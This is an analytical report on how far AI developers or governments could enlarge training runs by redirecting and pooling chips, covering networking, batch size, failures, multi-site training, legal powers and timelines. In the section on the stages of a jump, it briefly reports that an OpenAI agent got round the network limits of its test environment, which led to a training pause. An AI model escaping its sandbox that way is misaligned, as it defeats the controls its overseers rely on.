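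Inference needs far less communication than training. Each group of chips holds one copy of the model, and the chips within a group may split its computation using tensor parallelism. But the answer to one user does not depend on the answer to another, so the groups don't need to combine their results. A developer can spread thousands of groups over several continents. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, concludes that a shift towards inference reduces the need for very large single data centres.

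### Turning a serving site into a training site

Setting up a large training cluster can take a lot of work even when the buildings already exist. According to Converge Digest, Meta emptied five neighbouring data centres to make room for 129,000 H100s. It moved their workloads elsewhere, dug trenches for new fibre, quadrupled the network capacity and designed robots to move the racks. *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that the sites were serving users at the time and that Yee Jiun Song, the Meta vice-president responsible, called taking them down "extremely expensive".

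Much of that effort went into power, cooling and moving hardware, which a developer could skip if the right chips were already in place. It might still have to rebuild the network, partly because training a model takes more memory than using it to answer questions (inference). Inference in 8-bit arithmetic needs about one byte per weight. Training also has to store gradients and running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes in a common setup. A model with two trillion weights would fill at least 25 H100s for inference and 400 for training, so servers that used to work separately would need fast links joining them into much larger groups.

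Ordinary internet connections are much too slow for standard data parallelism between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that a business connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) would take just under a second to send the gradient of a model with only 560 million weights.

### The limit on useful batch size

A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights and lets more chips work on the same step. But the estimate eventually becomes accurate enough that more tokens barely improve it. The critical batch size is roughly the point where this happens.

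Suppose a run already uses batches of the critical size, and the developer brings in ten times as many chips to finish it sooner. It could make the batches ten times larger. In a standard approximation, the number of steps needed is proportional to

1 + critical batch size / actual batch size.

This falls from 2 to 1.1, so the run finishes only 1.8 times as fast. The developer uses ten times as many chips for a little over half as long, so training the same model takes 5.5 times as much computation.

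It could instead keep the batch size and give each chip a tenth as much work. The calculations would then take a tenth of the time, but the exchange between sites would take as long as before. A step that used to take 5 seconds of calculation and 0.25 seconds of exchange would take 0.75 seconds in total, 7 times as fast. With a hundred times the chips, it would be 17.5 times as fast.

The limit is less severe if the developer wants a larger run rather than a faster one. Epoch AI, extrapolating from published experiments, assumes that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens. A developer with ten times the compute would typically make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger. The critical batch size would then grow 1.8-fold, so the run would have 1.8 times as many steps. To keep the run at 100 days, each step would have to finish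 in 56 per cent of the original time, which ten times as many chips could achieve. However, the network would have to send gradients that are 3.2 times larger, and send them 1.8 times as often.

Training steps can only be so short, which limits the size of a run. Epoch AI estimates this limit at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP for a run of up to nine months on modern hardware. The world's whole stock of chips could perform only about 1.2e29 FLOP in 100 days, so the network would limit a run well before batch size did.

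### Chips of different kinds

A total in H100-equivalents combines different kinds of chips, which may not work well together. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that Nvidia earned most of its AI revenue from its newer B300 and less than 10 per cent from the H100. According to Epoch AI, Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips, while Meta, xAI and Microsoft mainly use Nvidia's.

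Different makes of chip require different low-level software, and a training program that runs well on one may need a lot of rewriting for another. Meta (2024) describes its training jobs as much more closely tied to the hardware than its other work, with software that depends on specific chips and networks. This is a particular problem for Anthropic, which uses Trainium chips in Indiana, Nvidia chips at the Colossus sites and Google's TPUs.

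Differences in speed are easier to handle. Suppose half the chips in a run are H100s and half are Blackwells, which are 2.5 times as fast. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the Blackwells spend most of each step waiting for the H100s, and the run operates at only 57 per cent of the chips' combined speed. The developer can avoid this by giving the faster chips a larger part of the batch. This is simplest when each site has only one type of chip and the sites exchange only gradients.

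### Failures

In conventional training, one broken chip can stop the whole run, because all the others need its results. The average time between failures in a run is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. If each chip fails once a year, a run on 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and a run on 2.4 million has one every 13 seconds.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, simulates the effect of chip failures on training. The team assumed that each chip fails once a year and that reorganising the run after each failure takes tens of seconds. They compared a run that stops completely, a run that can continue on fewer chips after a pause, and runs divided into groups of chips that keep training when another group stops. The table gives the percentage of chip time that went to useful training.

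| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group, stops completely | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| One group, continues on fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 4 separate groups | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| 16 separate groups | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

The central estimate for today's largest run is 400,000 H100e, or about 160,000 Blackwells, so a run ten times larger would need about 1.6 million Blackwells. In the simulation, growth to that size cuts useful time from about 88 to 50 per cent if the chips form a single group that can continue on fewer chips, but useful time stays at about 90 per cent if they form 16 separate groups. Real losses would depend on how reliable the chips are. The team chose the simulation's failure rate for illustration, and it ran its training experiments on only about a thousand chips. Still,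 the simulation gives a good reason to divide a very large run into groups, even if all the chips are at one site.

### How much fits on one site

The largest single data centres are now big enough for a run several times the size of today's largest, according to Epoch AI's figures for late 2026. The central estimate for the largest run is 1 per cent of a stock of 40 million H100e, so a site listed in the table at 3 per cent, for example, could do three times that run's computation in 100 days.

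| Data centre | Main users | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 3.7% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 2.5% |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | 2.0% |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 1.9% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft, OpenAI | 769,000 | 1.9% |

A tenfold jump would need 4 million H100e, or nearly all the chips in the four largest data centres. Those centres serve rival developers, so a single developer would have to combine a larger number of smaller sites. Epoch AI's site data suggest that OpenAI could reach about 2.6 million H100e, or 6.5 times the central estimate, at five American sites: Abilene, Fairwater Atlanta, Fairwater Wisconsin, and two smaller Microsoft sites, Goodyear and Project Osmium. OpenAI would have fewer if Microsoft uses some of those chips itself.

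Google's computing power is more scattered. The 16 Google sites that Epoch AI expected to be working by early December have a total of about 2.4 million H100e, and the largest, at Pryor in Oklahoma, has about 310,000. Google would therefore have to combine sites even to match the central estimate for today's largest run. But the sites in Omaha, Papillion, Council Bluffs and Lincoln, all in or near eastern Nebraska, are close together and have about 500,000 H100e in total.

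Most of the world's chips are in smaller installations. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's September count averaged roughly 160,000 H100e each. A run a hundred times the size of today's largest would require all of them and the 56 per cent of world compute outside them. However, single sites are growing fast. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, almost enough for a run ten times the size of today's largest without any long-distance links.

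### A ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites

In a study of decentralised training, Epoch AI worked out what a very large run over many sites would require. In its scenario, new data centres would sit beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each plant with about 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre fibre ring would connect the sites. The data centres would have 10 gigawatts of power in total, enough for about 51,000 racks with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, or 3.7 million chips.

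At 30 per cent utilisation, these chips would perform about 5e28 FLOP in 100 days. That is 100 times the compute used for Grok 4, but the study counts 8-bit operations. The chips amount to about 9.3 million H100e, or 23 per cent of the late-2026 stock. Using the 16-bit reference conversion and the same utilisation, the run would total about 2.4e28 FLOP, or 20 times the central estimate for today's largest run.

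Epoch AI chose pretraining as the hardest case. The model has 72 trillion weights, of which it uses 4 trillion for each token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. That is far more than the about 30 trillion used for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. Finding enough good data would be a separate problem.

The network calculation has three steps:

1. Epoch AI estimates a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens. The run then takes about 1.8 million steps, and each has to finish in 4.8 seconds.
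2. The study allows the exchange to take 5 per cent as long as the calculation, or a little under 0.25 seconds. Even if none of the exchange overlaps with calculation, the run is then only about five days longer.
3. The gradient is about 1.1 million gigabits at 16 bits per weight. A link of 6 million Gbps between neighbouring sites can send it in about 0.19 seconds, and the signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel round the ring.

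Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but would add little to the total cost. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for the switches, against about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks. It concludes that the run is technically feasible, but expects developers to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them.

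The batch size is the weakest point in the calculation. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If that were also the limit here, the run would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and a 0.21-second exchange after each step would lengthen the run by almost 80 per cent. The study also leaves out the failures that Google's team simulated. All 23 sites work in lockstep, so they count as a single group. At the assumed failure rate, a group of 3.7 million chips would spend well under 40 per cent of its time on useful training.

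The study describes sites that a developer plans from the start, with identical racks and dedicated fibre. A developer that suddenly redirected existing chips would have neither, unless it had already connected its data centres. The cost of fibre would hardly matter, but getting permits and digging trenches through several states would take time.

### Training across sites in practice

Developers already train leading models in more than one building. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on 2 to 20 groups of 8,960 TPUs in two to four nearby buildings. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* describes a Meta cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs in five buildings, with up to 3 kilometres between chips. Meta trained Llama 4 on this cluster, which is probably the one for which it emptied the five data centres.

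Developers have trained models less often across longer distances. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft is building a network to train models across several regions, and its plan includes the Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin. Those two sites had about 1.2 million H100e in total in 2026, less than Colossus 2 alone. Meta also plans to connect millions of GPUs across several regions, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

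All of these rely on fast dedicated links. Another line of research tries to use slower links by exchanging data less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their weights and apply the result to a shared model, from which they all continue. Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic a hundredfold.

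The original method still produces very heavy traffic when every site sends its whole model at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces at different times while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, also lets sites train at different speeds. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, counts updates from sites that have processed more data more heavily, and leaves out any sites that have failed. A site that has fallen behind receives the latest model weights when it returns.

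*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google used this method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of only 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than conventional training over such links. In other training runs, Gemma 4 models trained with the method averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 per cent for conventional training. Google also combined two generations of TPU in one run with no loss of performance. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 Gbps.

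Other groups have reported similar results. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) found that exchanging only part of the gradient reached nearly the same accuracy as exchanging all of it, in substantially less time. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that in the original DiLoCo, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so a failed exchange can make training unstable. Its version does not require all sites to synchronise at once, which keeps the chips busier, though in some experiments the model learned a little less well.

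These experiments are encouraging, but they are far smaller than a leading run. A model with two trillion weights would need about 330 to 830 Gbps between sites if bandwidth grew in proportion to model size. That is roughly one standard channel on a fibre that can carry 64, so large data centres could probably get it without digging new trenches. How well the model would learn is harder to predict. A small loss of accuracy at 12 billion weights might grow or shrink at a hundred times that size, and adding sites means processing more data between exchanges, which has diminishing returns much like a larger batch. A developer would take a considerable risk by first trying the method on its most expensive run.

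### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is much easier than pretraining to split among scattered chips. Generating the model's attempts at tasks is inference, so many separate groups of chips can share that work. A central group uses the attempts' scores to update the weights, and only the chips in that group have to exchange gradients at high speed, as chips do in pretraining.

The traffic between the central group and the other sites is modest. The sites send their attempts as text, which takes up little space. The central group sends each site a fresh copy of the weights from time to time. For a model with two trillion weights at 8 bits each, sending a copy takes 160 seconds over a 100 Gbps link, and the site can keep using the old weights in the meantime.

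Chips that serve users are well suited to this work because they already run the model, often in the same groups and with much of the same software. A site with a poor long-distance network can take part. Chips can also join or leave without stopping the run, so even those that are idle only at night could generate attempts for a few hours.

The fraction of the run that still needs tightly linked chips follows from the number of operations and the utilisation. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, and training on it takes about 6, so training accounts for three quarters of the FLOP if the developer trains on everything it generates. But generation keeps chips much less busy, so it takes most of the chip time. If training reaches 35 per cent utilisation, then

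tightly linked fraction of chip time = 0.75 × utilisation of the whole run / 0.35.

At 10 per cent utilisation for the whole run, the central group needs about 21 per cent of the chips. Across Denain and Wu's range of 5 to 20 per cent utilisation, it needs 11 to 43 per cent. The share is somewhat lower if the developer discards many attempts before training, as it might when every attempt at a task fails and comparing them teaches the model nothing. About a fifth is a reasonable central figure, though it is calculated from typical values rather than measured.

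On that basis, Colossus 2 could serve as the central group for a run on about 7 million H100e, even if all the other chips were spread around the world. Developers have also made reinforcement learning a large part of some runs. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining for Grok 4.

More chips do not speed up reinforcement learning indefinitely either. Updates happen in sequence, so an update that depends on an hour-long task has to wait for that task to finish, however many other attempts are running. The developer can keep generating attempts with old weights in the meantime, but those attempts are less useful for training the current model. Adding more attempts per update also helps less once the central group has a clear enough signal.

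### How much of a jump would remain

The table below gives the author's own estimates of the fraction of the raw multiplier that would remain after these losses, compared with a normal run of the same type. They are for a developer that already has working links between its sites and has tested its software on them.

For a tenfold jump in pretraining, perhaps 70 per cent of the redirected chips would have suitable memory, software and networks. If the developer splits the run across separate groups of chips, failures and coordination might cut their output to 90 per cent of normal. Less frequent exchanges and larger batches might cut what the model learns per FLOP to 85 per cent of normal. Together, these guesses imply that a little over half of the redirected compute would be effective (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.85). For reinforcement learning, the equivalent guesses are 90, 95 and 90 per cent, which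 give about three quarters.

| Raw multiplier | Chips required | Remaining in pretraining | Remaining in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 4 | One very large site | 0.9 (0.75–1) | 0.9 (0.8–1) |
| About 10 | Many sites of one developer | 0.5 (0.25–0.7) | 0.75 (0.5–0.9) |
| About 100 | The whole world stock | 0.25 (0.1–0.4) | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) |

The last row is much lower for pretraining because no developer has shown it can train one leading model on every make of chip at once. Nvidia's chips are the largest compatible group, at a little over 60 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022. Many of them are in small or poorly connected sites. The figure for reinforcement learning falls less because adapting a model to run on several makes of chip is easier than training it on all of them together.

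Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2026 has a raw multiplier of about 5 to 9. Adjusting for training across many sites lowers this to roughly 2.5 to 4.5 for pretraining and 4 to 7 for reinforcement learning.

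## How much a government could add by pooling chips

A company can redirect only the chips it uses and any others it can rent, but a government could combine rival companies' chips and make their customers wait. It can do this only on its own territory or with companies under its jurisdiction, and it has few suitable chips of its own. According to Epoch AI, the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025.

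### Which countries have the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made in China. The table applies these shares to a working stock of 40 million H100e at the end of 2026.

| Location | Million H100e | 100-day run on every chip (FLOP) | Multiple of the world's largest run (central estimate) | Multiple of the country's own largest run |
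|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29 | 8.7e28 | 72 | 72 |
| China | 4 | 1.2e28 | 10 | 120 to 1,200 |
| All other countries | 7 | 2.2e28 | 18 | – |

With Grok 4 as the baseline, the American multiple would be about 170. The last row combines many countries, so only the American and Chinese governments could clearly achieve a tenfold increase with chips on their own territory.

China's total is the less certain of the two. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for known Chinese systems as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies China had about 2 million H100e, or 10 per cent of all the chips sold by then. If smugglers brought in 1.6 million, the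 top of the 90 per cent interval, China would have had nearly 3 million, or about 15 per cent. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* discusses a figure of 1,882 exaflops for China's AI compute in 2026, which equals about 1.9 million H100e if those are 16-bit operations. A range of 4 to 6 million H100e seems reasonable for China's total at the end of 2026.

China's largest run is also much smaller than America's, as far as outsiders can tell. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the country's biggest open models, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If DeepSeek trained it on 30 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth, pretraining took roughly 9e24 FLOP. The food-delivery company Meituan trained a model of similar size, LongCat-2.0, on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half*. At half an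 H100e per chip, the cluster could perform about 8e25 FLOP in 100 days. The table therefore assumes that China's largest run was between 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP, though an undisclosed one could be larger.

A pooled Chinese run could therefore be a much larger relative increase for China than a pooled American run would be for the United States, while still being only a seventh the size of the American run.

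### Chips at home and chips abroad

American companies often build data centres in other countries, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario "AI 2027", estimated that at the end of 2024 Chinese companies owned 9 per cent of the world's AI compute and companies from outside both China and the United States owned another 9 per cent, which leaves 82 per cent for American companies. If American companies had the same share today, they would own about 33 million H100e, so at least 4 million would be outside the United States.

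The US government could give orders to the owners of those chips, but the country where the chips are located controls the buildings and the electricity. For example, a campus planned for Abu Dhabi could reach 5 gigawatts, and the Emirati company G42 will build and run it with American companies. If the United Arab Emirates objected to an American order, the companies would face conflicting demands from the two governments.

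Chinese companies mostly keep their own chips in China, but they also rent chips abroad. Dean guessed that Chinese users had about half of the "rest of the world" chips at the end of 2024, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore. Including these chips raised China's estimated share of use to 14 per cent. Beijing could tell a Chinese company what to train on rented chips, but it could not stop the foreign provider from switching them off, and the United States has already moved to restrict such rentals in South-East Asia. In a confrontation, Beijing could therefore count only on the chips inside China.

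### What combining rival fleets adds

If the five leading American developers still use 38 per cent of the world's working chips, as they did at the end of 2025, their combined fleet is now about 15 million H100e. A 100-day run on all of it would use 38 times as much compute as the central estimate for today's largest run, compared with 10 to 18 times for a run on OpenAI's whole fleet.

Berg and Ho (2025) similarly estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that putting American compute under one organisation would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, even if that project still used the same fraction of its chips for its largest run. This fits the American stock of 29 million H100e, which is about four to seven times OpenAI's fleet.

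A government that pools chips can enlarge the training run both by gathering more chips under one organisation and by assigning a larger fraction of them to the run.

### Two forecasts and how they compare with 2026

Dean forecast that the world's AI compute would grow from 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. In his forecast, China keeps about 12 per cent of the total but pools it in a single national effort. Chinese companies and the state devote 90 per cent of the country's compute to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work), up from between 20 and 40 per cent. This gives China's effort about 12 million H100e by the end of 2027, enough for a 100-day run of 3.6e28 FLOP. The American companies stay separate in the forecast, and the leading one has 15 to 20 million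 H100e.

Berg and Ho instead modelled an American project. They assumed the government would start it, consolidate private compute, and spend about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project (0.4 per cent at its peak, or $122 billion a year today) or the Apollo programme (0.8 per cent, or $244 billion). Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would buy enough chips for a run of 1.2e29 FLOP. A second calculation, based on Nvidia's sales in the United States, gave 27 million H100e by the end of 2027 and a run of about 3e29 FLOP. Their headline figure is 2e29 FLOP, about 500 times the compute for Grok 3, then the largest known run.

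These totals are for 8-bit operations at 40 per cent utilisation. On that basis, 27 million H100e would perform about 1.9e29 FLOP in 100 days, which matches the headline figure but not the 3e29 figure. The reference conversion gives 8e28 FLOP for the same chips and period.

| Quantity | Forecast | Estimate from 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 (Dean) | 18 million H100e | 16 million working, 20 million sold |
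| World stock, end of 2026 (Dean) | 40 million H100e | 40 million working (30 to 50 million) |
| American stock (Berg and Ho) | 27 million H100e at the end of 2027 | 29 million at the end of 2026 |
| Largest run finished by early 2026 (Dean) | 4e27 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4, the largest disclosed) |

Dean's forecast of the world's stock of compute has held up very well. The training runs he forecast look much too large, because he assumed that the leading developer would spend about 40 per cent of its compute on them. In his forecast, a run now under way would use about 5 per cent of the world's stock for nearly a year and reach 2e28 FLOP by March 2027, and no publicly known run comes close to that.

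The United States seems to have reached Berg and Ho's total a year early and without a national project. The chip purchases they thought a government might have to organise have already happened, so the US government would only need to pool the chips.

Pooling installed chips would also need less new electricity than Berg and Ho's scenario, because those chips already have power. Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts. This is probably too low, because they reduce each server's power in line with its 40 per cent utilisation, and a chip that is waiting for data still draws a good deal of power. Dean's figure of 550 watts per H100e in 2027 gives about 15 gigawatts. The amount of power needed would matter mainly if the government wanted to move all the chips to one place.

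China's 12 per cent is the most doubtful part of Dean's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. China could then keep its share only by importing chips, legally or illegally. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) cites a Chinese press report that large technology companies there are increasingly buying export-controlled Nvidia chips directly.

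### Legal powers over private chips

The US government's main tool for pooling chips is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Its first title lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before others. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government could order a cloud company to rent its chips to the project ahead of existing customers. The Act protects a company from damages if obeying such an order makes it break another contract. Five companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a handful of orders could cover most of it.

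Governments have used the Act often, including more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic by Berg and Ho's count. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. In AI, its main recent use has been to expand supply. Sofi (2026) reports in *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout* that President Trump issued two determinations under the Act in April 2026 on electricity grids and large energy projects.

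Raw Story's *Hegseth's Pentagon floated stunning intervention to force ousted CEO's return* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders discussed going much further, by using the Act to press Nvidia to restore Jensen Huang as chief executive. That was only a discussion, and no president is known to have used the Act to take working AI chips from the companies using them.

Outright seizure would be harder. Berg and Ho write that the Act allows the government to requisition resources for generating energy, but Congress let the Act's general requisition power lapse in 1953. Another possibility is eminent domain, the power to take property in return for compensation. Collins (2026) reports in *70% of Americans don’t want data centers built nearby* that authorities are using it to obtain land for data-centre infrastructure. Using it to take chips would be new, and the federal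 government would need a law authorising it.

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition private property, with compensation, once it has ordered mobilisation. In peacetime the state can use quieter means, such as investment. ETO reports that the Chinese government was among the investors in a 50 billion yuan funding round for DeepSeek, although the founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control.

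### Obstacles, and how far a government could get round them

It is far from certain that a government would try to pool chips. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would come to see such a project as necessary around 2026 or 2027. The LessWrong post *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* compares AI with electricity, aerospace and the internet. A commenter replied that those industries had no single hard step for a state to control, whereas AI has the training cluster, much as nuclear weapons have uranium enrichment. The reply is a good argument that a state could take control of AI, but a weaker argument that it would. No project that pools private chips is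 publicly known so far.

Taking every chip in the United States for 100 days would shut down the main chatbots, coding tools and recommender systems, along with much of cloud computing. Rent would be the smaller part of the economic cost. At $2 per H100e-hour, it would be about $140 billion, a little more than a year of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak rate. The government would also compensate companies for lost business, and customers abroad would look for suppliers that the American government could not commandeer.

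A government could avoid much of this by claiming new chips instead of working ones. Judging by the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, chipmakers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, they would reach about 11 million in the last quarter of 2026, with perhaps 8 million going to the United States. Once installed, those chips alone could do a run 20 times the central estimate without interrupting existing users. Priority orders for new goods are also the best-established use of the Act.

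Companies and their customers would probably sue if the government took working chips. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. A similar ruling today could stop a 100-day run partway through. The government would have a stronger legal case for priority orders, because Congress has authorised them. Courts would also be more reluctant to intervene during a war.

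Berg and Ho warn that a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips, which would ruin any plan that depends on buying them. Chips already installed would keep working, so redirecting them would become one of the few ways left to enlarge a training run.

Incompatible hardware is a bigger problem for a state than for a company, because the state would inherit Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips along with each developer's private software. The problem is worse in China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* concludes that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pretrain large models. LongCat-2.0 shows that pretraining a large model on them is possible. China's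 sites are also small. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts one of the largest at 81,000 H100e, so a pool of 4 million H100e would take about 50 sites of that size. Such a pool would suit reinforcement learning better than pretraining.

A government also cannot simply requisition the people who know how to do a large training run. The Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts from its priority orders, so researchers could resign. The US government would do better to choose one developer, leave its team in place and give it the other companies' chips. That would also avoid merging rival training methods, but those companies would have little reason to help.

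Rivals would probably find out if a government pooled chips, because it would be hard to hide millions of customers losing service. Satellite images might not reveal the pooling, since they can show that a data centre is running but not what it is computing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that the Chinese state has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers, and warns of sabotage as well as espionage. With a seventh as many chips, China could not match a pooled American run, which would make sabotage more tempting.

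If the US government took half of the chips in the United States, an arbitrary but less destructive fraction, the raw multiple would be 36. The technical losses estimated for runs across many sites would reduce it to roughly 13 for pretraining and 22 for reinforcement learning. If the Chinese government took half of China's chips and kept a third of their compute after such losses, it could do a pretraining run of about 2e27 FLOP. That is less than twice the central estimate for the world's largest run, but 20 to 200 times larger than China's largest.

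## How long a jump takes, and how the headroom refills

Even a government that already controlled every chip it needed would wait months for a result. Someone has to decide on the run, engineers have to prepare it, the training has to finish, and the developer has to test the model before releasing it.

### The stages of a jump

The durations in this table are rough estimates. In the fast case, a company's leaders agree and its sites already have working links. In the slow case, a state pools several companies' chips and chooses a longer run.

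| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| Preparation | 6 weeks | 9 months |
| Training run | 100 days | 9 months |
| Testing and release | 1 month | 3 months |
| Total | about 6 months | about 2 years |

Companies can make big decisions about training within days. An OpenAI agent got round the network limits of its test environment on 20 September 2026, and by 25 September the company had announced a pause in training its newest models, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Committing $20 billion of computing to one run would presumably take longer than stopping one, and a state would also have to issue orders and defend them in court.

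Preparation is the hardest stage to predict. The developer has to find enough data, adapt its software to more chips and test its methods on smaller runs. A jump also skips the intermediate run that the developer would otherwise do first. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that a run of 1e28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 1e27 a year earlier, but doesn't estimate how much better.

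Moving customers off the chips can be quick. Anthropic expected to be able to use Colossus 1 within a month of announcing the deal. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. A freeze like that works immediately, but it only stops demand from growing, so a developer that wants to free chips already in use has to cut service to existing paying customers.

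A developer may also have to restart a run from the beginning. OpenAI decided to begin a new run rather than resume the one involved in the September incident. If a developer abandoned a tenfold run after 60 of its 100 days, it would lose two months and about $11.5 billion of computing at $2 per H100e-hour.

### Why a run lasts months and rarely a year

A developer could enlarge a run without any extra chips by letting it continue for longer. Epoch AI's argument against very long runs compares runs that finish on the same date. A longer run performs more operations, but the developer has to start it earlier, with older chips and older methods. Suppose a run lasts L years, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. In its simplest form, the argument is that

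effective compute at the finish is proportional to L × e^(−gL),

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that computing per dollar grows 1.35-fold. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in the growth rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

For a developer that redirects chips it already has, the best length rises to about 11 months, because it gives up no chance to buy better hardware and only progress in algorithms matters. Faster research shortens the best length again, to less than seven months if algorithms improved sixfold a year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors.

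However, the curve is fairly flat near its peak. By the formula with g = 1.4, a 100-day run delivers 71 per cent of the best result and uses only 38 per cent of the chip time. A year-long run delivers 94 per cent, so the formula alone doesn't rule one out, but it shows that a developer gains little from running that long. The risk of finding a flaw late and pressure from rivals are further reasons to finish sooner.

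For these reasons, the effect of a jump arrives well after the jump. If a developer used 4 million H100e on one run, ten times the central estimate for today's largest run, it would pass the total compute of today's largest run after 10 days but need another 90 to finish. The developer could test copies of the model saved during training and use the finished model in its own research before release. Outsiders would see a result only at release, four or five months after the developer moved the chips.

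### Trend-years

Trend-years express a jump as the time in which ordinary growth would have produced the same increase:

trend-years = ln(multiplier) / ln(yearly growth factor).

| Multiplier | Growth of 5 times a year | 3 times a year | 1.8 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

The fivefold column uses the yearly growth rate of the largest runs over several years up to 2025. The last column uses a guess at the recent pace, 1.8-fold a year, which assumes the largest run grew from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP to 1.2e27 in about a year and a half. At that pace, the same jump would put the largest run much further ahead of the trend. The fivefold column is the cautious choice, since a secret run may have kept to the old trend.

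Trend-years grow with the logarithm of the multiplier, so very large multipliers add less than they appear to. At fivefold annual growth, each doubling adds only 0.43 trend-years, and going from 10 to 100 times adds as much as going from 1 to 10.

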